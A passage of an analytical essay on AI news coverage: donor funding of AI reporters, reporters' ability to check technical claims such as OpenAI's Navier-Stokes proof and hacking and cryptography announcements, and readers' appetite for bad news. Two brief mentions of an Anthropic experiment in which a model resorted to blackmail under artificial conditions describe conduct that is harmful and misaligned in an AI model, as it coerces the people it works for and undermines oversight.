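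*The Case for Journalism on AI*, which a member of the center's staff wrote in a personal capacity, argues that such reporting matters. It cites a *Financial Times* essay on "god-like AI" that reportedly helped create the political will for a British government taskforce, and it credits a Vox investigation with making OpenAI drop restrictive agreements with departing staff. Both are examples of journalism influencing policy or companies, which is different from donors influencing journalism. The writer insists that journalism is not advocacy and should start from questions. A recruiting notice, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, is less careful. It includes the ability to "drive engagement with specific policy proposals" among the reasons to become a journalist.

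### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

On 15 October 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of the company as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk. The nonprofits called the demands intimidation (*OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, NBC News, 2025). The Future of Life Institute was one of the groups in the story.

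Tani (2025) reported for Semafor, in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, that OpenAI complained privately to NBC News about who had paid for an article, not about the reporting itself. OpenAI pointed out that Tarbell paid the reporter and that the Future of Life Institute helped to fund Tarbell. NBC News quietly added a disclosure to the article.

OpenAI was right about the disclosure. When an organisation accuses a company in a news story, readers should know if that organisation has given money to whoever pays the reporter, and NBC News should have told them on the day of publication. However, the complaint is no reason to think the story was wrong. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor.

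The disclosure also didn't mention that, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Moskovitz's foundation and Tallinn account for 97% of Tarbell's recorded income, so a story that damages OpenAI could in principle benefit the fellowship's main funders. Nothing suggests that either man sought such a story, and Tani notes that fellows have written critically about Anthropic too. But it would be more useful to tell readers about this connection than about a $150,000 grant.

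Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, replied that a strict firewall separates the center's funding from its fellows' work and that the center never directs assignments or angles. He found it "telling" that OpenAI was attacking the reporting without addressing its findings. Coefficient Giving said it had no part in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and the parent company of The Verge said the newsrooms' editors supervise the fellows, though none would discuss it on the record.

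Tani took a middle position. He wrote that the fellows had produced scoops, some of them positive about AI, but that editors might be wary of reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view when trust in the media is so low. Semafor had taken a Tarbell fellow earlier that year and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani asked a leading thinker on the ethics of nonprofit media for an opinion, but that person declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

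The arrangement is acceptable by the usual standards of nonprofit news. The Institute for Nonprofit News, whose rules AJI has adopted, allows donations for coverage of particular topics as long as the newsroom controls the content. OpenAI relies on similar tolerance when it funds news organisations. In 2026 it renewed a $5 million commitment to local news, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), which discloses Axios' own licensing agreement with OpenAI. The company also pays for engineers at local newspapers, according to its *Supporting journalism from classrooms to newsrooms*. This differs from paying a reporter to cover the industry, because engineers don't write articles about OpenAI. But a newsroom that depends on the company's money has a reason to avoid offending it, just as newspapers apparently avoided offending the car manufacturers that advertised in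 them.

### Influence without instructions

A firewall stops donors from ordering stories, but they can still affect coverage. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, from The Dossier, a newsletter very hostile to Tarbell, makes a good case that Tarbell exercises a form of editorial power when it chooses which reporters and proposals to fund, before any story is written. The newsletter adds that Tarbell's staff make the final decision when the outside judges of its story grants disagree.

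The choice of subjects matters too. For its grants in the summer of 2026 Tarbell asked for stories in six areas:

- the accountability of leading AI companies;
- AI policy and politics;
- explanation and analysis;
- governments and armed forces;
- effects on workers;
- developments in China.

A reporter could write a favourable story under any of these headings, but a proposal to investigate whether AI is improving cancer screening fits them less obviously than one to investigate OpenAI. Applicants may also differ from other reporters. Tarbell says it selects for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideology, but it advertised the fellowship on a forum for effective altruists, members of a charitable movement in which concern about existential risk is common. The Berkeley bootcamp suggests how a group could then converge on one message, even though the bootcamp's organisers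 encouraged disagreement.

Critics have tried to show the effect by reading what the fellows published. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* describes a review of articles by the 2025 fellows, which found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects. It mentions stories about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, biased models and the energy that data centres use. These are mostly the present-day harms that Allaham and colleagues found throughout the English-language press, and the review did not compare the fellows with other reporters who cover AI. If stories about cheating and energy count as serving donors who worry about extinction, then almost any critical story about AI does too.

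Tarbell's money probably has more influence on specialist AI reporting than on AI coverage as a whole. About 10% of all English-language news stories now mention AI, and a few dozen fellows cannot noticeably change that number. But in early 2025 one of Tarbell's staff estimated that only about 20 journalists in the world covered AI full-time, not counting fellows. If that was right, the 16 fellows of 2025 raised the number by 80%. The estimate is rough, and it comes from an organisation that benefits when the field looks understaffed. Even so, the fellowship could have considerably influenced investigations that take weeks and that other outlets then follow.

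That influence might make coverage more accurate. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom fellows have interviewed, wrote on Manifund that they had usually read the relevant paper, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors than the average journalist. He was recommending a $10,000 donation at the time, so he was not a neutral judge. He did add that in calling them "better" he did not mean that they agreed with him.

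Tarbell and its partners hold data that could settle much of this. The center keeps records of applicants, including those it nearly chose. Researchers could compare the later articles of successful applicants with those of runners-up who found reporting jobs elsewhere, using coders who do not know which group wrote each article to record its subject, tone, sources and errors. They could also compare each newsroom's AI coverage before and after a fellow arrived with coverage at similar newsrooms that had no fellow. Nobody has published either comparison. The effect probably depends on whether the newsroom would have hired an AI reporter anyway. If so, it mainly gains a salary, but if it could not afford one, it gains stories that would not otherwise exist. The latter may have been the case at NBC News, which announced large layoffs a month after its fellow started.

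### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The White House adviser David Sacks made a much broader accusation in November 2025. He argued that Americans distrust AI because of propaganda paid for by a network of billionaires, which he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of how people talk about technology, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports Weiss-Blatt's estimate that a few donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing that risk.

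Weiss-Blatt's case against the press is stronger than Sacks's version of it. She argued in Freethink that reporters quote warnings of catastrophe without mentioning the two overlapping movements behind many of them, effective altruism and "rationality", or the few people who fund both. A reporter who calls a think tank, a research institute and a campaign group may think three independent sources have confirmed a danger when all three depend on the same donor. Weiss-Blatt asks journalists to find out who is giving each warning, what ideas influenced it and who funds the work, but not to reject the warnings. This is good advice, and it applies equally to think tanks that receive money from AI companies.

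The grant records support only part of the claim about money:

| Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|
| More than $1 billion | Weiss-Blatt's estimate of a few donors' spending on existential risk from AI |
| $336 million | Coefficient Giving's grants for AI safety since 2014 |
| $665 million | A gift of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute in 2021 |
| $26 million | Recorded grants to the Tarbell Center, 2022–26 |
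| $1.2 million a year | The Future of Life Institute's planned spending on digital media creators |

The second and third figures come from Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*, a secondary compilation. Together they add up to about $1 billion, so Weiss-Blatt's total is plausible if it includes the whole cryptocurrency gift. But the institute may not have spent that gift, and much of the other money paid for technical research, some of it at AI companies. Only a few per cent of the total clearly went to journalism and online video. Sacks's description of a billion-dollar plot to turn the public against AI therefore has little support.

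A small budget does not prove a small effect, since neither Farrell nor Wetts found that richer organisations were better at getting their climate messages into newspapers. AI safety advocates may also have influenced the news by persuading people whom reporters were going to quote anyway. Weiss-Blatt cites a 2024 claim by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the rationality movement's main forum, that the forum's ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Habryka has an interest in saying so, but if he is even partly right, some of the warnings that journalists now hear from chief executives began with the advocates, and records of grants to newsrooms would not reveal this influence.

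Sacks's evidence for an effect on the public was a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in press freedom, economic growth and much else, so the gap cannot be attributed to one group of donors. Stronger evidence would be American opinion changing after the spending began, and changing most among people who had seen the material. The timing also fits poorly with Sacks's claim. Weiss-Blatt observed in the Freethink article that the public mood had shifted over the previous year from seeing AI as a threat to seeing it as an opportunity, yet the donors were still spending throughout that year.

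Americans mostly worry about AI risks other than extinction, which is the simplest reply to the claim that donors frightened the public about it. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that the risks people fear are cheating, bias and lost jobs, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. This is good evidence against the claim, at least before the autumn of 2026. It is weaker evidence on whether donors increased worry about AI in general, because Frame's creators and Tarbell's reporters also cover jobs and other present harms.

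Other people also spend heavily on how the public sees AI. Besides the industry's super PACs, OpenAI bought the technology talk show TBPN for a price reportedly in the "low hundreds of millions", according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026). At that price, the purchase cost several times the total that donors are recorded as giving Tarbell. Some foundations that fund criticism of AI want less attention paid to future catastrophe than Tarbell's donors do, so newsrooms seeking money to cover AI can choose between the two. The Ford Foundation's *Pulitzer Center on Crisis Reporting* grant gave $525,000 to train 1,000 journalists so that policy debate would focus on "real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios". Ford also supports Humanity AI, a coalition of funders that plans to spend more than $500 million over five years on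 work on democracy, labour, education and other subjects, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 million to advance AI by and for people*. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that the coalition's first grants included some for journalism.

### Advocates' doubts about their own campaign

AI safety advocates seldom talk as though they control the news. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who runs a research nonprofit, told Frame's creators that nobody outside the movement would understand its vocabulary. One of the bootcamp's founders said she had watched "nerds" try to explain their ideas and fail. In online discussions, supporters complain that the other side communicates far better, and they argue over how to respond. Some want to put out short, shocking messages now and add qualifications later. Others reply that careless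 talk would lose them the trust they have earned by arguing carefully.

Groups that raise money to improve communication have a reason to say that communication is poor, so these complaints are not proof of failure. CJ the X, a video essayist who has advised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the advocates are too close to Silicon Valley, and says the people running the bootcamp use AI more than anyone else CJ knows. CJ advises them to give up control of the narrative, but doubts that they are willing to "let go of being right". Transformer's reporter argues that most people who are angry about AI resent Silicon Valley for intruding on their lives, and that the movement might have to let people who do not yet care about extinction take the lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and critic of the company, worries that many advocates are "too cozy" with AI companies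 to propose anything that would hurt the companies much.

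## Can journalists assess the technical claims they report?

Companies and campaigners can give a reporter a misleading claim, but the reporter and editor decide whether to publish it. One explanation of poor AI coverage is that newsrooms publish many such claims because they can't tell a sound technical claim from a weak one. If so, the press would make mistakes about AI even if nobody tried to influence it.

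### Why AI claims are hard to check

Few reporters have technical training. Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist with a master's degree in computer science, argued in a 2024 essay republished by Nieman Lab that computer scientists can earn more as software engineers, and that a general newspaper gains little by hiring them because most of its readers won't notice whether the technical details are right. He added that a rigorous reporter may even cost the newspaper money by talking an editor out of a sensational story.

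Surveys of journalists tend to measure how they use AI, not whether they can judge claims about it. For *Journalism in the AI Era* (2025), the Thomson Reuters Foundation surveyed more than 200 journalists in the Global South and emerging economies. Over 80% used AI tools, but only 13% said their newsroom had an official AI policy. A reporter who uses AI every day to transcribe interviews may still be unable to tell whether a safety test was well designed.

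An untrained reporter can ask an expert, but Lee found that good sources are especially scarce in computer science. Many of the most knowledgeable people work for large companies that forbid them to talk to the press, and academics are often unwilling to. Experts also disagree on some questions, so two reporters who each ask one AI researcher about the chance of human extinction could get opposite answers and have no way to choose between them.

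Deadlines prevent much of the checking that a trained reporter could otherwise do, and AI companies hold much of the evidence. The companies decide who may use an unreleased model, and only they know what went into its training. Even a reporter with enough expertise and time couldn't repeat a company's test without access to the model.

### What reporters do instead

If an AI company announces that an unreleased model can break into corporate networks, a reporter who can't test the claim still has to write about it.

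The easiest course for a journalist is to repeat the company's claim and attribute it. Every sentence in the story may be true, but the company has chosen which results to publish and how to describe them. Readers will be too frightened if it has exaggerated what the model can do, and not frightened enough if it has left out more worrying results.

Many reporters would add a quotation from somebody who doubts the claim. This is fair when experts are divided, as they are about the risk of extinction. But whether the model can break into those networks is a factual question, and a sceptic who has never used the model doesn't know the answer. Quoting both sides makes the question look like a matter of opinion, much as balanced reporting once did with the causes of climate change.

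The reporter could also write about the dispute over the announcement. The company says it is being responsible, a rival calls the announcement a stunt and a senator demands a hearing. A reporter can confirm these positions by telephone, and conflict helps to get a story published. Readers learn who is angry with whom, but the story is now about the motives of the people describing the danger rather than the danger itself.

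A more useful story would explain what evidence could settle the question and who holds it. A journalist can write that story without knowing computer science, but it is hard to sell to an editor because its main finding is that nobody outside the company knows the answer.

### How much comes from the sources

The best-known figures on reporters' reliance on companies come from *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), a study of the British press. Nielsen later summarised the results in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, an essay for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. Nearly 60% of the articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

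These figures show where stories started, not whether reporters believed what they were told, since a product launch can lead to a hostile review. The same team also read the articles more closely and found, more tellingly, that coverage tended to present AI as able to solve almost any problem. Nielsen also cites a Canadian team who found that established media treated AI more as business news than as science and quoted very few critics. From this and other research, Nielsen concludes that reporters often take the industry's claims at face value.

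Most of this research predates the surge of coverage that followed ChatGPT. Since then, the leaders of several AI companies have both promised breakthroughs and warned of catastrophe. Reporters who depend on those companies as much as before could now be passing on their alarm instead of their optimism.

Research on health news shows more directly how errors pass from source to story. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the journal articles they described and the 668 news stories that resulted. Between a third and two-fifths of the press releases overstated the research, depending on the kind of exaggeration.

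| Kind of exaggeration | News stories that exaggerated when the press release did | News stories that exaggerated when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from a correlation | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration was therefore already in the press release, though reporters added some of their own. The comparison does not prove that press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because a press officer and a reporter might each overstate an exciting result independently. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage, so universities seem to have gained little by exaggerating.

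The same comparison would be harder to make for AI. The health researchers could check each press release against a peer-reviewed article, but an AI company often writes both the technical report and the announcement. Some errors also first appear in the news coverage. For example, headlines about Anthropic's blackmail experiment did not mention its artificial conditions.

### Q* and the letter nobody had seen

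In November 2023, a few days after OpenAI's board fired and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that staff had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. The discovery was Q*, a system that could solve grade-school maths problems. Reuters acknowledged it had not seen the letter, and The Verge soon quoted a source who said the board had never received one.

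Lee found the story baffling. Computers have been better than people at arithmetic for decades. Q* reportedly solved word problems, which are harder for a computer, but it was not obvious why that would bring AI close to human intelligence. Reuters left readers with a vague impression of a huge breakthrough and no means of judging it. It did not mention that OpenAI had published research six months earlier on solving maths problems by breaking them into small steps. Lee had the training to read that paper and other recent public research, and inferred from them that OpenAI was probably building a system to search through many possible solutions.

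Later events supported the Reuters story more than this criticism might suggest. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry, and that September the company released the resulting model, o1, which reasons at length before it answers. Two years after that, an OpenAI system solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Progress in maths turned out to matter, though nothing has shown that Q* itself threatened anyone. Lee's complaint about the missing context holds whether an editor dismissed the story as hype, and so missed an important line of research, or ran it as an emergency, and so misled readers about the danger.

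### The Navier-Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The claim was about ability rather than risk, but OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented it as a way to inform the world about "the pace of AI progress", and it added to that week's argument about whether AI companies were moving too fast. The claim is a good test of whether reporters can assess technical claims because mathematicians could establish who was right.

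The equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = ν∆u + f,  with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force, such as a propeller. The problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. It has four official versions, and proving any one of them solves it. Versions A and B state that flows with no outside force always stay smooth. Versions C and D state that some flow breaks down, and they allow an outside force as long as it is smooth. OpenAI's system proved C and D, using a force. Reporters therefore had to find out whether a proof that uses a force counts, and the official wording shows that it does.

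Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* got this right on the day. It explained why the force has to be smooth and quoted Charles Fefferman, the Princeton mathematician who wrote the official description, as "thrilled that the problem was solved". Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* appeared even earlier, before OpenAI had replied to the magazine's questions. It reported that the problem as written was solved, but that many experts think of it without a force and might consider this a loophole. *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), in the Indian general newspaper The Pioneer, also handled the claim well, explaining that the problem has four versions and that OpenAI had established the two that amount to a disproof.

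The technology site The Next Web had more trouble. Its first report, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026), followed a press call and may have been accurate when it appeared, though OpenAI's page with the proof carries the same date. In a follow-up, *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the site acknowledged that the proof was now public. But it left the question of whether a forced solution counts "for mathematicians rather than for a technology desk", although the site could have looked up the answer.

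The Next Web tried to infer the answer from OpenAI's behaviour instead. OpenAI had said it would not claim the prize, and the site reasoned that a company with an unambiguous solution would have claimed it. OpenAI said it was not claiming the prize because it only wanted to report on its models' progress. That may not be the whole truth, but a company's decision not to claim a prize is poor evidence about the mathematics when the official problem is available to read.

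The follow-up also confused two results about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had solved a version with an outside force, and OpenAI's agents had solved one without. The Next Web credited Buckmaster and Alpöge with OpenAI's result. It then treated OpenAI's offer to recognise the pair's priority as a response to Buckmaster's public complaint, although OpenAI says the offer came first, on 6 September. Reporters make mistakes like these when the material is unfamiliar and they don't have time to reread it.

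Other coverage both understated and overstated the result. A blogger, Josh of Arc (2026), in *What the Hell Happened This Week?*, told readers that OpenAI had "not fully solved" the problem, which is wrong by the official wording. *Scientific American* overstated the consequences when it called the equations "fatally flawed" in its second article, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. As Quanta Magazine explained, the equations treat a fluid as endlessly divisible when real fluids are made of molecules, so the result has no immediate practical consequences. Cook, in *Navier-Stokes in the news*, also complained of an older misunderstanding, that the task is to "solve" the equations, which engineers have done numerically for decades.

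Reporters could cover the credit dispute without understanding the mathematics. Buckmaster posted a statement just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's tools, and Buckmaster wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained its model on their private sessions. According to The Pioneer, Buckmaster said this was not an accusation.

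Reporters could draw on two different denials from OpenAI. At a press briefing, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that the pair's work had influenced the company at all, Scientific American reported. OpenAI's written statement was more careful, saying that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem, but that the company could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. It also acknowledged that rumours, which it later traced to the pair, had prompted its effort. Four days later, Josh of Arc was describing the "discovery" that OpenAI might have taken the work by scraping a private session, though nobody had discovered that. As The Next Web rightly observed, no outsider can inspect the training process, so checking the proof cannot settle where the ideas came from.

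An anonymous Belgian researcher objected in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that the BBC and the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* had mentioned the quarrel only briefly. The researcher feared that uninformed readers would remember only that AI had solved a famous problem. The researcher had a point about credit, since both teams relied heavily on ideas from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

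Early reports also gave different impressions of how independently the AI had worked. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI had finished the job with a single prompt. OpenAI said its staff had given different groups of agents different versions of the problem and moved useful results between them. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, an OpenAI researcher compared the staff's role to a bumblebee's. Readers who worry about AI acting without human direction would want to know which account was right, but on 8 September OpenAI held most of the evidence.

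The mathematics was unusually easy to check because OpenAI had published its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem, as Quanta Magazine pointed out, but they do not have to trust the company. Caution was still common two days later, when the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) said the problem "may finally have been resolved".

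Some early judgements did not last long. On 22 September, NPR ran a report by Brumfiel (2026), *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, in which mathematicians said they were learning little from the solution. By late November, Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, had followed a two-part explanation of OpenAI's construction with a shorter proof that removes several of its stages.

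*Scientific American* had warned that nobody knew whether the method could be extended to work without a force. On 20 November, Tao (2026) announced in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster had found a breakdown in the Navier-Stokes equations without a force, again with heavy use of AI. Lei and Ren describe it as a different type of breakdown from OpenAI's, so the magazine's caution about the method was reasonable. But a reader who concluded from the force that AI could not manage the harder version would have been proved wrong within 11 weeks.

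### Hacking and secret codes

Journalists can seldom test claims about an AI model's dangerous abilities themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so much better at hacking than earlier models that the company would restrict access. It gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Most reporters could not try it, and the people who could were in Anthropic's own programme. A reporter could repeat the warning or quote someone who thought it was marketing, but neither would show how good the model was at hacking.

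In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished finding software flaws from exploiting them (turning them into working attacks), two skills that are easily confused. The model was much better at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear whether it was also much better at finding them in practice. Anthropic was therefore right that there had been a leap, but sceptics had reason to doubt part of what people took it to mean. A reporter in April could not have measured either skill, but could have asked which one the company's evidence was about.

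Epoch AI's review shows that outsiders without access to the model can sometimes do better than repeating a claim or balancing it with opposing views. It was not a fully independent test, since much of the public evidence probably came from Anthropic and its partners. The review also took about two months, and by then Anthropic was releasing a similar model for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

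Reporters had even less information on 5 December 2026, when the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They had good reason to withhold these details, which could help attackers, but without them neither a reporter nor nearly any expert a reporter might call could tell whether the announcement was accurate or exaggerated.

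Reporters could still look for indirect evidence. The companies had brought forward their own move to newer cryptographic standards to the first half of 2027, an inconvenient step that suggests they believe what they say. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. This is better evidence than a company's word, but the agency had been relying on a briefing from the US government, which had learned of the weaknesses from the companies. The statements from the companies and the two governments are therefore not three separate confirmations.

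The limits of the claim matter as much as its truth, and reporters could include them without knowing any mathematics. The companies said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public, and the *Financial Times* reported that they did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Bitcoin's price still fell sharply. A story that omitted these limits would be more frightening than the companies' announcement.

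### Errors in both directions

If reporters' main problem is that they can't check claims, we would expect some of their mistakes to exaggerate AI's dangers and others to play them down. Lee gives examples of both from technology reporting. Journalists pitching a story about the next big thing have a reason not to ask hard questions, because the answers might leave them with no story. This helped Elizabeth Holmes get on the covers of *Forbes* and *Fortune*, even though the technology at her blood-testing company, Theranos, did not work. Journalists pursuing a scandal, by contrast, have a reason not to look for an innocent explanation.

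Coverage of driverless cars shows the second problem. In 2023 *The Washington Post* reported that fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot had surged, but it did not report how far Teslas had driven with Autopilot on. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the system makes driving more or less safe. Later that year the driverless taxi company Waymo reported that its cars had covered more than 7 million miles with 75% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Another reporter told Lee that he would write something short about this that nobody would want to read.

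Complaints about AI coverage are similarly divided. Nielsen quotes a computer scientist who called it "sensationalised crap", and reports that many technologists privately complain of an obsession with killer robots. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru says the same news organisations hype the technology whenever it is in fashion. Poor checking of technical claims would explain why there are plenty of examples of both problems.

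It can't explain a consistent slant so easily. Suppose that sources give reporters A claims that exaggerate AI's dangers and R claims that play them down, and that reporters fail to catch a share p of each. The published errors will then lean towards alarm by

p × (A − R)

If exaggerations and false reassurances are equally common and reporters miss the same share of each, they will publish as many alarming errors as reassuring ones, however badly they check. If there are 30 exaggerations and 10 false reassurances and reporters miss half of each, they will publish 15 alarming errors and five reassuring ones. Training that halved the share they miss would reduce the excess from ten to five, but alarming errors would still outnumber reassuring ones by three to one.

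Something else must cause the slant, and the obvious candidate is reporters' sources. Before ChatGPT, much of what reporters heard about AI came from companies with products to sell, and stories that quoted only people with a stake in the product were far more favourable than the rest. Editors may also prefer one kind of story to another, or reporters may check some claims more strictly than others. An untrained reporter may easily find someone to dispute a prediction of human extinction, but have much more trouble finding anyone who will examine a company's assurance that its safeguards work. Poor checking would then itself slant coverage, in this example towards reassurance.

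Sumner and colleagues' results fit this account, since reporters mostly reproduced the exaggerations in press releases. But the study counted only exaggeration, not how often reporters leave out a real danger or make an important result sound trivial, as some did with Navier-Stokes.

### Do specialist reporters do better?

The Navier-Stokes coverage suggests that specialist journalists handle technical conditions better. *Quanta*'s article was good enough for experts to rely on. The day after OpenAI's announcement, a computer scientist admitted on the blog Computational Complexity to still trying to understand what had happened, and the blog's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) referred readers to *Quanta* to catch up.

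But this is one event and a handful of articles, and the pattern has exceptions. *Scientific American* is a specialist publication too, and it still called the equations fatally flawed. *The Pioneer* got the four versions right mainly by following OpenAI's explanation closely. Repeating a source works well when the source is accurate, but a reporter who can't check the claims can't know whether it is.

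Readers may account for part of the difference. When Lee worked at Ars Technica, a technology site whose readers include many software engineers, commenters would point out even slight errors within minutes. General newspapers seldom get such corrections. Specialising in a subject other than the technology offers less protection against error. Business magazines, for example, put Holmes on their covers.

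In coverage of AI risk, technical knowledge should help most with claims about what a system did. A specialist is more likely to notice that researchers had closed off a model's other options before it resorted to blackmail, or to ask how many miles the cars had driven. Technical knowledge should help less with forecasts of extinction, because experts disagree about them and nobody can verify a forecast the way Lean verifies a proof. A well-trained reporter might describe that disagreement more accurately, but would still have to decide how much space to give each side.

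In the meantime, Lee suggests that donors fund temporary posts at universities or think tanks for experts who explain technology clearly and would answer reporters' questions. This could help newsrooms that will never afford a computer scientist. It would also let the donors choose which experts reporters call, so it would raise the same objection critics have to the Tarbell fellowships.

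## How do audience attention and framing affect coverage?

Readers might explain why AI coverage leans towards alarm or reassurance, if poor checking cannot. Editors once had to guess which stories sold newspapers. News websites now record how many people see and click on each headline, and editors can use those figures to rewrite a headline, move a story up the page or decide what to assign next.

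### From clicks to headlines

The website Upworthy, founded in 2012, relied on such figures more than most. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a single story. Upworthy then showed the most promising ones to visitors at random and compared their click-through rates:

click-through rate = clicks / impressions

An impression is one display of the headline to a visitor. At its peak, Upworthy reached more people than *The New York Times*, and other publishers learned from its methods.

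Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used Upworthy's records from January 2013 to April 2015 to find out which words attracted readers. They analysed 12,448 experiments with 53,699 headlines, which visitors saw about 205 million times and clicked on 2.8 million times. Each experiment compared headlines for the same story, so the subject could not explain why readers clicked on one more often than another.

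In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one extra negative word would raise the average click-through rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%, or roughly three more clicks for every 10,000 showings. That gain is big enough for a large website to detect and benefit from, but too small to make an unpopular story popular.

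The results for particular emotions are more relevant to AI. Sad words increased clicks, fear words reduced them, and anger words had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that fear and anger words would both attract clicks. If these results hold for AI stories, a headline about a translator who lost her career might attract more readers than one about fear of extinction. This is a guess, because the researchers did not examine AI as a topic, and Upworthy's readers had chosen a site that advertised itself as a source of positive news.

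People may also share stories they would not click on. Robertson and colleagues note that reading is private while sharing is public, and that earlier research linked fear and anger to sharing. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* points out that if negative articles are shared more, journalists would have a reason to produce more of them. According to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, social media ranking systems reproduce and often intensify newsrooms' older preference for drama and bad news. A newsroom that depends on social media could therefore draw the opposite conclusion about a frightening headline from one that depends on visitors to its home page.

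Headline tests influence how editors present stories they have already decided to run. The tests could make AI headlines gloomier without changing the articles or how many are published. They affect which stories get covered only if editors also use the results to decide what to commission.

### The taste for bad news

Clicks on one American website cannot show what people elsewhere respond to. In *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019) tested whether people in 17 countries on six continents react more strongly to negative news. They showed 1,156 people seven BBC World News reports in random order, some negative and some more positive, and measured heart rate and tiny changes in skin sweat.

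In one study, people on average reacted more strongly to negative news reports than to positive ones. But about two in five showed no such bias or reacted more to positive news, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why does so much news seem negative?* (2019). The University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* adds that the bias was not statistically significant in every country. Dubèl and colleagues repeated the study in 2024 and found what they called suggestive evidence for the main result, according to the replication database FORRT.

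Soroka suspected that audiences, not just angry or sceptical journalists, were responsible for the amount of bad news. The experiment supports this only in part, because participants watched the reports they were given rather than choosing their own, and a report that makes people sweat may also make them switch channels. Reactions also varied between individuals, which suggests that outlets could publish more good news and still keep an audience.

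An appetite for bad news that people share across countries also does little to explain why coverage differs between those countries. Piper and Pearman found that North American stories about AI were more cautionary than stories from China, India and the Middle East. Audience appetite alone could produce that gap only if it differed greatly between countries, and Soroka and colleagues found that it varied among individuals more than it followed any simple national pattern.

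### Readers or owners?

A newspaper in a conservative town may lean right because its readers do or because it has a conservative owner. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, separated these influences for American daily newspapers in four steps:

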